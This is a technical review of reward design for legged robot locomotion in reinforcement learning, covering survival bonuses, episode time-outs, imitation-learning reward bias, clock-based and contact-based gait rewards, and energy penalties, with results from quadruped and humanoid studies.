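Survival bonuses distort published scores. According to Mania and colleagues, a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 5,000, and slightly more if it falls forward at the end. Earlier researchers had counted the task as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points, but a robot can reach the first threshold without walking and the second by walking very little. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000, which corresponds to an average speed of at least 0.8 m/s.

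The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks from 2018, avoids the problem differently. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every episode of its walking tasks lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls. The robot can't escape any penalties by falling, and it earns little until it gets up, so it has a reason to learn how.

On its two-legged walking task, the suite also multiplies the posture score by a speed term, (5m + 1)/6, where m rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches the target speed. Standing upright without moving therefore earns a sixth of the maximum. Because the suite doesn't end the episode when a robot falls, the simulator spends many steps on robots flailing on the ground. This is probably one reason why researchers training real robots usually do end the episode after a fall.

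### Falls and time limits

Episodes also end when time runs out. Rudin and colleagues reset each robot after 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so that it would keep encountering new terrain. Treating these time-outs like falls distorts the critic's value estimates, because a time-out results from the training schedule rather than from what the robot did.

With their weights, perfect tracking earns 0.03 per step, so a robot that walks perfectly has an expected return of 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3. If the algorithm treats the time-out as a fall, the last state of the episode seems worth only 0.03. The robot can't observe the clock, so that state looks the same as a mid-episode state worth 3, and the critic learns a value between the two.

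The remedy is bootstrapping, which means filling in the missing future with the critic's own prediction. If the robot moves to state s′ and receives reward r, the training target for the critic is

- r after a fall
- r + γV(s′) at any other step, including a time-out

where V(s′) is the return that the critic predicts from s′. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this can matter. They trained the Hopper with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps, and it went on hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

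Rudin and colleagues found that bootstrapping raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground, though learning could still succeed without it. They note that many PPO implementations avoid the issue by assuming that time-outs come only at the end of a batch. That doesn't work with 24 steps per batch, because one episode then spans about 42 batches. Reda and colleagues also saw large gains from bootstrapping with TD3, particularly on the Ant and on HalfCheetah, which has no fall condition, so it always runs to the time limit. The original Gym interface did not distinguish time-outs from other endings, but Gymnasium now reports them separately.

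The opposite mistake, bootstrapping after a fall, would remove most of the incentive to avoid falling, because the critic's prediction would replace the rewards the robot had lost. An alive bonus would then do little to keep the robot upright.

When the time limit is part of the task, as in a race, the robot needs to observe the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues gave a Hopper this information in episodes of 300 steps, and it learned to leap forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Without the remaining time, and with a discount factor of 1, the Hopper learned to stay in place and collect its alive bonus.

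### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

The sign of a reward also matters when a neural network supplies it. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's recorded movements from the policy's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a movement came from the expert, and the policy's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

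In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that the positive formula is a hidden alive bonus. They froze an untrained discriminator so that it always output 0.5, which made the reward the same at every step. The policy still scored around 1,000 on the Hopper, about a third of the expert's score, although it had learned nothing from the expert. Since the Hopper gives a bonus of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, the policy had probably learned little more than to stay upright.

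An always-positive reward encourages a robot to delay finishing a task that it should finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A policy that goes back to state 1 once before finishing earns the reward for the first move twice. With rewards of 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and 0 for going back, the expert's path is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06. In a test where a simulated arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, the positive reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. Similar rewards can make a robot hand hover near its goal.

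A more accurate discriminator would not solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a perfect discriminator that gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. At a discount factor of 0.99, an expert that finishes in 50 steps earns about 39R, while an agent that loops forever and takes the expert's action on every other step earns about 50R.

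Mostly negative rewards cause the problem described at the start of this section. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots the policy's clumsy movements. Kostrikov and colleagues found that when the reward formula allows both positive and negative values, rewards at this stage tend to be negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early.

Their solution is to learn the value of ending an episode instead of assuming it is zero. They add an artificial "absorbing" state, which the robot enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state too. Ending an episode then becomes valuable if the expert's episodes normally end at a goal, and falling lowers the robot's return if the expert never falls. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The method takes some extra engineering, since,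 as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, each environment needs a wrapper that adds the extra states.

### How recent humanoid rewards handle survival

Rudin and colleagues' reward for ANYmal has no alive bonus or termination cost. It doesn't need a large bonus or cost because the tracking kernels are always positive, so they act as a small alive bonus. Even a robot that stands still earns some reward, which it would lose by falling.

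Seo and colleagues increase penalties gradually, which supports their alive bonus. An unskilled robot faces only weak penalties, so its net reward is less likely to be negative when it might learn to fall. For copying human motion, they use termination conditions modeled on those of DeepMimic, a 2018 method for teaching simulated characters from recorded motion clips.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, train the Unitree G1 to copy up to 184,206 recorded motions. Their survival bonus has a weight of 1.0 and their tracking terms have a total weight of 4.5, so the bonus supplies about 18% of the positive reward when the robot tracks perfectly. A single joint outside its position limits incurs a penalty of 10, which is more than the maximum positive reward for that step. If the robot could not bring the joint back, it would get a higher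 total reward by falling and ending the episode, despite the bonus. Usually it can, so the penalty should be brief.

Neither group reports varying the size of the bonus. Their robots work on real hardware, so a modest bonus is compatible with good results, but this gives little evidence about how much the bonus contributes or whether a different size would work better.

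## How can a reward prescribe a gait?

A robot can stay upright and follow a speed command without walking. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha et al., 2024) reports that Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, learned to jump along with both feet together when trained on terms for velocity and body orientation alone. Designers usually prevent this either by using a clock to write the timing of every footstep into the reward, or by adding a term that makes hopping score lower than walking and leaving the timing to the policy.

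### Swing, stance and the clock

The clock-based reward comes from Siekmann and colleagues, who called it periodic reward composition. A foot carries no load while it swings and stays still while it bears weight, so a reward can enforce a step pattern by penalising force on a foot that should be swinging and speed in a foot that should be standing.

The cycle time φ runs from 0 to 1 and then starts again, regardless of what the robot is doing. Each foot spends a share r of the cycle in swing and the rest in stance. The reward for one foot is

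R = −I_swing(φ) × q_force − I_stance(φ) × q_speed

where I_swing is 1 during the swing phase and 0 otherwise, and I_stance is the reverse. The two measurements pass through kernels that keep them between 0 and 1:

- q_force = 1 − exp(−F²/100)
- q_speed = 1 − exp(−2v²)

If F is in newtons, a force of 20 N gives a penalty of 0.98, so a swinging foot that presses on the floor with the weight of two kilograms is penalized almost as much as one that bears the whole robot. The speed kernel rises more gradually, from a penalty of 0.02 at 0.1 m/s to 0.86 at 1 m/s.

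Siekmann and colleagues deliberately left joint angles, step length and foot placement out of the formula. The usual alternative was to reward the robot for copying a reference trajectory, a recorded or computed sequence of poses, but they argued that a single trajectory contains little of the variation a robot needs on uneven ground.

If the penalties switched on and off abruptly, a foot that landed one control step early would receive the full penalty. Siekmann and colleagues therefore treat the start and end of each phase as random times, drawn from a bell curve wrapped around the cycle, and train on the expected penalty. Near a boundary, the two indicators change gradually between 0 and 1, and at the boundary each is about one half. They found this made learning more stable and consistent.

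The second foot follows the same sequence, shifted by an offset. An offset of half a cycle gives walking, and an offset of zero gives hopping.

### One cycle of walking and one of hopping

With r = 0.5, the left foot should swing in the first half of the cycle and stand in the second. In a walking cycle, the right foot does the opposite. Suppose a foot in the air moves at 1 m/s and a foot on the ground bears weight without slipping. Ignoring the smoothing, the penalty summed over both feet and averaged over the cycle is as follows.

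| What the robot does | Walking clock (offset 0.5) | Hopping clock (offset 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in time | 0 | 0.93 |
| Hops in time | 0.93 | 0 |
| Stands still | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A robot that hops when the clock is set for walking receives no penalty for its left foot. Its right foot is in the air during the first half of the cycle, when it should be on the ground, and the penalty for its speed is 0.86. In the second half, the right foot is on the ground when it should be swinging, and the penalty for its force is 1. The average penalty over the cycle is 0.93.

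The same arithmetic shows how strongly the clock discourages standing. In the reward for their multi-gait policy, Siekmann and colleagues weight the foot penalties by 0.4 and the command penalties by 0.3, and add a constant of 1, which works as an alive bonus because every other term is a penalty. At a command of 1 m/s, a motionless robot loses 0.40 for its feet and 0.26 for its speed, which leaves 0.34. A robot that steps on the spot in time with the clock loses only the 0.26 and keeps 0.74. It can therefore collect most of the available reward without moving forward, so the policy is probably less likely to get stuck standing still than under speed tracking alone.

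Changing r and the offset gives other gaits. With an offset of 0.5 and r = 0.6, both feet are in the air for a fifth of the cycle, so the robot runs. Offsets between 0 and 0.5 give a gallop. Skipping needs four phases per foot instead of two.

### Why the policy needs to see the clock

Under this reward, the correct action depends on φ as well as the robot's pose. A robot with both feet on the ground should lift its left foot at φ = 0.1 and its right foot at φ = 0.6, though its joint angles may be identical at both moments. Without observing φ, the policy could not determine which foot to lift, and the critic would have to predict a single return for two different situations.

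Siekmann and colleagues give the policy the sine of each foot's position in the cycle, along with the share of the cycle that each phase takes up. In a walk, one sine is the negative of the other, and a sine takes almost every value twice per cycle, so these inputs alone do not determine the point in the cycle. Their network has memory, which presumably lets it distinguish a rising sine from a falling one. Singh, Benallegue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots*, used a network without memory and supplied both the sine and the cosine, which together identify one point in the cycle. This also avoids the jump in the input that would occur if φ were supplied directly and dropped from 1 back to 0.

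### Transfer to Cassie

Siekmann and colleagues first trained one policy per gait without reference motions, holding r and the offset fixed. Each run took 150 million samples and 24 to 36 hours. The walking, running, hopping, galloping and skipping policies all worked on the real Cassie robot.

Training a single policy for several gaits was harder. When they varied the offset and r together during training, the policy sometimes learned a lopsided walk instead of a hop, or a blend of all the gaits. They added a penalty for feet that drift apart during a hop, and another that applies only while the robot should stand. The resulting policy switched between gaits while moving. Outdoors, without using cameras, it hopped on and off a pavement and ran down five steps. The evidence is mostly video, with no count of attempts and falls, so it shows that the gaits transfer but not how reliably.

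### Four legs

The same principle works for a quadruped, with more offsets. Margolis and Agrawal used three, enough for the common gaits in which the feet land in two beats or fewer. The policy also receives the stepping frequency, body height, stance width and swing height as commands. An operator could switch a real Unitree Go1 between trotting, pacing, bounding and pronking (all four feet leaving the ground together) and vary its stepping frequency from 2 to 4 Hz.

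*Learning to Adapt through Bio-Inspired Gait Strategies for Versatile Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) gives a typical set of values.

| Gait | Cycle (s) | Share of cycle on the ground | Legs that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.40 | 0.50 | diagonal pairs |
| Run | 0.30 | 0.40 | diagonal pairs |
| Bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | front pair, hind pair |
| Pronk | 0.50 | 0.50 | all four |
| Amble | 0.50 | 0.55 | none, each a quarter-cycle apart |

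The run here is a trot with less time on the ground. Each diagonal pair of feet touches the ground for 40% of the cycle, so all four feet are in the air for the remaining 20%.

Margolis and Agrawal compared their policy with a baseline trained without any of the gait terms. In simulation at 1 m/s, the trot used 24 watts of mechanical power and the baseline used 35. At 3 m/s, the trot used 98 watts and the baseline 102, a difference well within the variation between runs. On raised platforms, which neither policy was trained on, trotting robots stayed up for 88% of the episode and baseline robots for 83%. The baseline was better at sprinting on flat ground, especially when combining high speed with fast turning. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the clock, because the baseline also lacked the terms for body height, stance width and foot placement.

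For a Unitree A1, *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sets the timing with a grid of zeros and ones instead of a clock formula. The grid lists which feet should touch the ground at each coming time step. The policy sees the next five columns, so a user can ask for irregular patterns, such as walking on three legs.

### Clocks in humanoid rewards

For full-size humanoids in simulation, Singh, Benallegue and colleagues changed the signs as well as the timing. Their indicators run from −1 to 1, so the reward encourages force on the stance foot and speed in the swing foot, and penalises the opposite. For the 100 kg HRP-5P, each step has 0.75 seconds on one foot and 0.35 seconds on both, so a two-step cycle takes 2.2 seconds. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Morisawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a clock-based policy walking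 on the real HRP-5P. The two clock terms have a combined weight of 0.45, against 0.2 for forward and turning speed. The robot crossed 25 metres of paved street and 30 metres of lawn, and it completed six of nine indoor trials over blocks, a mattress and foam.

Many later designs keep the clock but simplify the measurement. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025), a typical example, counts how many feet match the clock, with 1 for each foot that is on or off the ground when it should be. Each foot stands for 55% of the cycle, so both are down for about 10%. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, instead uses the clock phase φ to set a target foot height. Its term is highest when the foot follows that target, so it prescribes how high each step goes as well as when it happens.

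Seo and colleagues credit *MuJoCo Playground* for their foot-height term. Their short reward, which drops the air-time term, therefore probably still contains a clock.

### Walking without a clock

Van Marum and colleagues looked for the least restrictive cure for hopping. They found five changes that each turned the hop into a walk:

- a reward for body height
- a clock
- a different amount of exploration noise
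- a reward for changes in foot contact
- a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground

They chose the last one as the most reliable, and it needed no tuning.

The single-foot-contact term gives 1 if exactly one foot was on the ground at some moment in the last 0.2 seconds, and 0 otherwise. It makes up about a tenth of the reward available at each time step. The 0.2-second grace period allows for the moments in a walk when both feet are down and for a short flight phase, so the term does not exclude running. The policy can step quickly or slowly, and can change its rhythm from one step to the next.

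That freedom requires additional reward terms. With the single-foot contact term alone, the robot walked but took very frequent steps, so van Marum and colleagues added an air-time term. They also added terms for body height, foot direction, foot position in stance and arm posture. Their reward has 13 terms, several of which restrict the robot's style. It prescribes less about timing than a clock-based reward does, but it still constrains the gait.

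Newer results suggest that a humanoid may sometimes need no gait term. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 in simulation on a reward for following a commanded acceleration, and both robots learned to walk after about 13 minutes of simulated experience. Adding a generator that moves the feet alternately and lets the policy correct the motion made almost no difference. The G1 took 20 minutes with it and 21 without, and the T1 took 18 either way. These comparisons used stiff joint control, which probably made balancing easier, and the only command was to walk forward at 0.5 m/s. Van Marum and colleagues trained with commands of up to 2 m/s, where a policy may be more likely to hop.

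### The tests on Digit

Van Marum and colleagues compared three controllers on the real Digit robot: their own, one trained with the clock-based reward, and the one supplied by Agility Robotics. The clock-based reward came from the same university, and Alan Fern co-authored both papers, so it seems unlikely that the clock-based baseline was trained carelessly.

To push the robot repeatably, they hung a weight on a rope attached to the robot 122 cm above the floor, and released it after a set time. The pushes ranged from 79 to 214 N, the latter about half of Digit's weight, and lasted 200 to 500 milliseconds. They tried each push up to five times and stopped testing at the first fall.

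The single-contact controller withstood forward and backward pushes better than the clock-based one, though it failed completely at the strongest backward push. It resisted sideways pushes better in one direction than the other, and sometimes survived a strong sideways push after failing a weaker one.

The likely cause was the training, in which simulated pushes reached 800 N but lasted only 20 milliseconds, for an impulse of at most 16 newton-seconds. The strongest test push delivered 107 newton-seconds. Van Marum and colleagues kept the reward, trained again with pushes of 20 to 200 N lasting 200 to 500 milliseconds, and held each command for longer. The new controller, Single Contact++, survived every push, including pushes of 258 N for half a second in all directions.

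The clock-based controller was not trained with the longer pushes, so this perfect record mostly reflects the choice of realistic training disturbances, not the absence of a clock. The fair comparison is between the first two controllers, where the one without a clock did better, but only against forward and backward pushes.

The other tests gave a more mixed picture.

| Test | Agility's controller | Clock | Single contact |
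|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed at a 1 m/s command | 0.74 m/s | 1.04 m/s | 1.13 m/s |
| Drift while turning on the spot | largest over 30 seconds, up to 2 m | largest over 1 second | low |
| Energy per metre | lowest | higher | higher |

In the turning tests, the robot had to rotate at 0.5 rad/s for 1, 5 or 30 seconds. Van Marum and colleagues traced the clock-based controller's drift in the shortest test to the sudden change in its clock signal when it switched from standing to walking. Single Contact++ drifted least in every test, which they attribute to the longer commands in training.

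The clock-based controller did better in the speed test. The single-contact controller ran slightly below 1 m/s in simulation but overshot by 13% on the real robot, while the clock-based controller sped up only a third as much. With a fixed rhythm, speed errors come mainly from step length, which may explain the difference, but van Marum and colleagues offer this explanation only as a point for further study.

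Both learned controllers used at least 33 joules per metre more than Agility's and made the robot stomp audibly. Van Marum and colleagues suspect that the robot was constantly bracing for pushes. The energy figures are rough because they calculated them from the motors' positive mechanical work, using estimated torques. A hardware failure shortly before the deadline prevented them from measuring speed and energy for Single Contact++.

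### Recovery steps, standing and stopping

A clock-based reward sets when each foot may leave the ground, but a shove can require a step at any other time. During walking, the reward penalizes an off-rhythm recovery step until the foot lands. The conflict is worse in standing, where most clock-based rewards assign both feet to stance. *Architecture Is All You Need* treats this as a convenience because the clock term then doubles as the standing reward. *FORGE* (2026) has a separate standing term with a weight of 4. It gives 4 when both feet are on the ground but only 1 when one is, even if the robot lifted the other to catch itself.

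Van Marum and colleagues avoid this by giving the full single-contact reward at every step when the command is to stand, whatever the feet do. The robot still stands still, because the terms for smoothness, torque and posture are highest when it does. They also argue against rewarding two-footed contact because a robot stopping from a walk would put its feet down in the nearest position that qualifies, even if another stance would be more stable.

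When a clock sets the gait, stopping and starting need extra rules, because the command may arrive while one foot is in the air. In training, Singh and colleagues allowed switches into and out of standing only in the part of the clock cycle that calls for both feet on the ground. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) uses separate policies for walking and standing, and the robot finishes its step before switching between them. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) give the policy a label for standing, walking or running and turn reward terms on and off to match it. On the real G1, they tested standing, walking and the change from walking to standing, but not running.

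### What a clock makes possible

A clock is most useful when someone needs to know or choose the rhythm of the gait. It lets a user specify that a quadruped should pace at 3 Hz, which a single-contact reward cannot do. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* reports that a version without a phase signal was tedious to tune and still produced a gait far from natural.

The rhythm can still be adjusted after training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpan*, froze a humanoid's walking policy, ran its clock input at several speeds at once, and trained a second network to blend the resulting actions. This helped the robot move from walking to jogging and running. A faster rhythm alone did not produce a proper run, so they also added a reward for compressing and rebounding the legs like springs.

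A fixed rhythm seems most harmful on rough ground, because a foot hits a bump before the clock's scheduled contact. Singh and colleagues gave the policy one extra output that moves the clock forward or back by up to 0.125 seconds per control step. In simulation, the policy used this output to shorten the cycle from 2 seconds to about 1.55 when walking at 0.4 m/s. On ground with bumps of up to 4 cm, the height used in training, the fixed and adjustable clocks did equally well. At 7 cm, the robot stayed up for an average of 8.5 seconds out of 10 with the adjustable clock and 7.0 with the fixed one. They did not test the adjustable clock on the physical HRP-5P, because the resulting motion was less predictable and required more safety measures, and early checks suggested a larger sim-to-real gap.

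Others have since put adjustable clocks on real humanoids. In *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025), the policy for the full-size LimX Oli sets its stepping frequency, and penalties keep that frequency between 0.7 and 1.3 and discourage abrupt changes. *TactileStep* goes further and infers each foot's phase from its height, motion and contact. A foot that is falling and close to the ground counts as about to land, and one that has just made contact counts as landing. The soft-landing rewards therefore apply when the foot actually lands, whether early or late.

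## Does penalising energy produce natural gaits?

A clock and a single-foot-contact reward both specify part of the gait. An energy penalty instead reduces the reward as the motors do more work, without specifying footsteps, so training favours the way of moving that uses the least energy at the commanded speed. The idea comes from biology. If animals walk, trot and gallop because each gait uses the least energy over some range of speeds, a robot trained to save energy should develop similar gaits.

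### Ways to charge for effort

The mechanical power of a joint is its torque multiplied by its angular velocity. Power is positive when the motor drives the joint and negative when it brakes the joint. The table shows the values of four penalties for three joints that each apply 10 Nm. One joint drives a limb at 5 rad/s, one brakes a limb moving at 5 rad/s, and one holds a limb still.

| Penalty | Formula | Driving | Braking | Holding | Total |
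|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed power | Σ τq̇ | 50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive power | Σ max(τq̇, 0) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Absolute power | Σ \|τq̇\| | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Squared torque | Σ τ² | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Signed power subtracts the energy absorbed in braking from the total. Over a full stride at constant speed on level ground, the body's kinetic and potential energy return to their starting values, so the signed total equals the energy lost to impacts, slipping and friction. Absolute power counts braking as energy used. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun et al., 2024) uses absolute power because a motor does not recover energy when its torque opposes the motion. Only squared torque penalises standing in a deep crouch. Both power measures are zero there because the joints are not moving,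 which is one reason they are poor proxies for battery use.

To compare robots of different sizes, researchers use the cost of transport:

COT = E / (Mgd)

Cost of transport is E/(Mgd), where E is the energy used, M the robot's mass, g gravitational acceleration and d the distance. A 12 kg robot that uses 40 joules per metre has a cost of transport of 0.34. Biologists usually leave out g and give joules per kilogram per metre.

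### The argument from horses

The usual source for the biological argument is a 1981 study by Hoyt and Taylor, which Taylor summarised in *Force Development During Sustained Locomotion* (1985). Within each gait, horses moving over the ground chose the speed that used the least metabolic energy per unit distance. Going faster or slower in the same gait used significantly more. The minimum was the same for walking, trotting and galloping.

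The energy each gait uses per unit distance therefore forms a rough U when plotted against speed, with trotting's U to the right of walking's. Two gaits use the same energy at the speed where their curves cross, which biologists call the energetically optimal transition speed. Hoyt and Taylor found that the animals changed gait at about these speeds, though their measurements of the transition speeds were not rigorous.

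Models give similar results without any animal data. Polet and Bertram (2019), in *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking*, minimised energy in a four-legged model that could use any of more than 2,300 footfall sequences. A four-beat walk and a two-beat run used the least energy, and the model switched between them at a realistic speed. In the optimal-control studies in *An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion* (2018), a gallop used the least energy at high speed, but there was little difference in energy use between the trot and the tölt, a running gait with more evenly spread footfalls.

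The gait that uses the least energy may also depend on the body. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, derived a condition under which trotting saves energy by preventing the body from pitching. The condition depends on the length of the back and the body's resistance to pitching, so a robot with unusual proportions may not get the energy savings that a horse gets from trotting.

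### A reward made of speed, energy and survival

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tried the idea on the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped. Their reward has three parts:

r = r_forward − 0.04P + 20v\*

r_forward = −20|v\* − v| − v_y² − ω²

Here v is the forward speed, v\* the target speed, v_y the sideways speed, ω the turning rate and P the signed power of all 12 motors. The last term, 20v\*, is an alive bonus. The reward has no terms for air time, foot height, posture or smoothness.

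The bonus exactly cancels the penalty for standing still. A motionless robot loses 20v\* for missing its target speed and gains 20v\* for being alive. Its joints do not move, so P is zero and so is its total reward. For a robot that moves straight ahead at or below the target speed, the same cancellation leaves

r = 20v − 0.04P

The reward adds 20 for each metre per second and subtracts 0.04 for each watt. Moving therefore gives a higher reward than standing as long as the robot uses less than 500 joules per metre, and the gaits it learned used between 31 and 91. Without the bonus, every step would have a negative reward and the robot could gain by falling. The reward also rises steadily from the first centimetre per second, whereas a narrow tracking kernel is almost flat at such low speeds. The robot learned to stand still around epoch 500 of 15,000, and then began to move.

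Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights, and a different gait emerged at each speed. They compared the policies' energy use in simulation with that of a model-predictive controller (MPC), which uses a model of the robot to plan its contact forces and follows a footfall sequence set by an engineer.

| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy, energy per metre | MPC, energy per metre | Saving |
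|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | four-beat walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

The MPC does not optimise energy, and its swing-leg motion is predefined. The large energy savings at low speed therefore show that the learned policies were energy-efficient, but not how much of the savings came from the choice of gait.

The same footfall patterns appeared on the real A1. At the highest speed, it galloped for a few seconds and then settled into a bounce, landing on all four feet at about the same time and spending roughly half of each cycle in the air. It averaged 1.71 m/s against a target of 1.5 m/s, while the two slower policies came within 6% of their targets.

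Fu and colleagues compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, v²/(gh), where h is hip height. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number.

| Robot or animal | Walk | Trot | Bounce (canter or gallop in animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

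The match with sheep is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Froude number depends only on speed and leg length, and the researchers chose the target speeds. The animal figures also come from transitions between gaits, while the robot's come from steady movement. The order of the gaits, from walk to trot to bounce, is better evidence because the reward did not specify it.

### What else the robot needed

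Without the energy term, all the policies tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency, which could burn out real motors. But penalising energy was not enough by itself. When Fu and colleagues kept the energy term and trained on flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. The successful policies had trained on slightly bumpy ground, which probably ruled out gaits that barely lifted the feet or that a small disturbance would upset.

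The training set-up also ruled out many odd postures. An episode ended if the body sank below 0.28 m, rolled past 0.4 radians or pitched past 0.2 radians, and the policy could move its joint targets by at most 0.4 radians from the standing pose. The resulting gait therefore came from minimising energy within these limits.

On much rougher ground, the same reward produced an irregular walk because rocks cut some leg swings short. Fu and colleagues count this in the reward's favour, because animals also step irregularly on natural terrain.

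### One weight for every speed

A single policy trained on randomly chosen speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speed, where bouncing would have used less energy. Fu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning several gaits at once. They then trained one new network to imitate the three single-speed policies, gradually reducing the imitation while using the ordinary reward to train it at the speeds in between. The new policy changed gait smoothly on the real robot.

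Liang and colleagues blame the reward instead. Power rises steeply with speed. By the energy figures above, the A1 used about 11 watts walking, 40 trotting and 131 bouncing. A tracking kernel gives the same maximum reward at every target speed. An energy weight that subtracted 0.1 from a maximum of 1 at the walking speed would subtract about 1.2 at the bouncing speed, so the robot would get more reward by standing still. The bonus of 20v\* partly avoids this because it grows with speed, though the energy penalty still rises from 6% of the bonus at the walking speed to 17% at the bouncing speed.

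Liang and colleagues call their solution adaptive energy regularisation. It divides the power by the robot's speed:

R_energy = exp(−Σ|τ||q̇| / (1000|v| + 500|ω|))

For a robot moving straight ahead, the fraction is the energy per metre divided by 1,000, so the same weight can work at all speeds. The exponential keeps the term between 0 and 1, like the tracking terms it is added to. Cutting energy use from 100 to 50 joules per metre raises the term by only about 0.05, but once the robot tracks its command well, few other terms offer a comparable gain.

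With an energy penalty weight of 1, a single policy for the Unitree Go1 used a four-beat walk up to about 0.4 m/s, a two-beat walk up to 1.1 m/s, a trot up to 1.7 m/s and a trot with flight phases above that. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed. The method still needed penalties for collisions, abrupt actions and body tilt, because the energy penalty alone did not control the Go1's behaviour.

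Liang and colleagues describe the energy weight as not very sensitive, but their results suggest a fairly narrow usable range. A weight of 0.5 saved little energy. At 1.5, the robot stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s.

An energy penalty that isn't divided by distance can still produce an efficient gait. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, penalised absolute power on the Unitree Go2 and gradually raised the penalty's weight during training. This turned a bounding gait into a trot and lowered the cost of transport by 76%, but the robot trotted at every commanded speed and never learned to walk. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because the penalty was not divided by distance.

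At 1.5 m/s, an energy penalty made the A1 bounce and the Go1 and Go2 trot. The robots, simulators and other reward terms differ, so the results are not directly comparable. The way each team measured energy may also matter. A bouncing robot does a lot of braking when it lands, and signed power subtracts that braking power from the total while absolute power adds it. Signed power could therefore give bouncing a low energy penalty, although none of the three teams tested this.

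Penalising energy use also discourages a robot from lifting its feet. The Go2 raised them only 2.3 cm on flat ground. With a map of the terrain ahead, it raised them 5.7 cm on uneven ground. Without the map, the robot held a front leg out to feel for obstacles and made little progress. As Kordos and colleagues increased the energy weight, the cost of transport fell, but so did the difficulty of the terrain the robot could cross.

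### Do animals change gait to save energy?

The biological argument is less secure than robotics papers often suggest. Farley and Taylor (1991), in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses*, found that horses began to gallop at a speed where galloping used more energy than trotting, but switching reduced the peak forces on their muscles, tendons and bones. Horses carrying weights switched at a lower speed but at the same force, which suggests that force was the trigger.

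Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues reached the opposite result in *The energetics of the trot–gallop transition* (2003). On a level treadmill, their horses' highest steady trotting speed averaged 5.09 m/s, and the energy curves for trotting and galloping crossed at 5.11 m/s. On a 10% slope, both speeds fell to about 4.4 m/s. Peak forces should be about the same on a slope as on the level, so if force triggered the transition, the transition speed would not have changed. The researchers could not explain why their results differed from Farley and Taylor's, and acknowledged that forces on the hind legs might rise on a slope.

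Between 5.09 and 5.71 m/s, the horses switched back and forth between trotting and galloping. Neither theory explains why they returned to a trot, because galloping used less energy and produced lower forces in that range.

In *Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues (2018) tested whether animals instead change gait when their steps become unsteady. They compared energy use with variation in stride duration across nine species. Only the brush-tailed bettong and the Australian water rat changed gait at the energetically optimal speed and saved energy by doing so. Five species kept walking at speeds where the faster gait would have used less energy. Stride variation peaked near the transition and fell after it in every species except the water rat.

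This is good evidence that energy is not the only trigger for a gait change, but weaker evidence that unsteadiness is the cause. The team reconstructed the data for six species from published summaries, and an animal's stride may become irregular because it is about to change gait. The two explanations also overlap because correcting an unsteady stride takes extra muscle work, as Granatosky and colleagues point out.

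Even if animals save metabolic energy by changing gait, a robot's power penalty measures mechanical power. Taylor argued that the metabolic energy used in running depends on how quickly muscles must develop force, not on the mechanical work they do. At the change from trot to gallop, the ratio of metabolic to mechanical power was 32 for a 10-gram animal and 0.59 for a 100-kilogram one. A gait that minimises joint work therefore does not necessarily minimise a horse's oxygen use.

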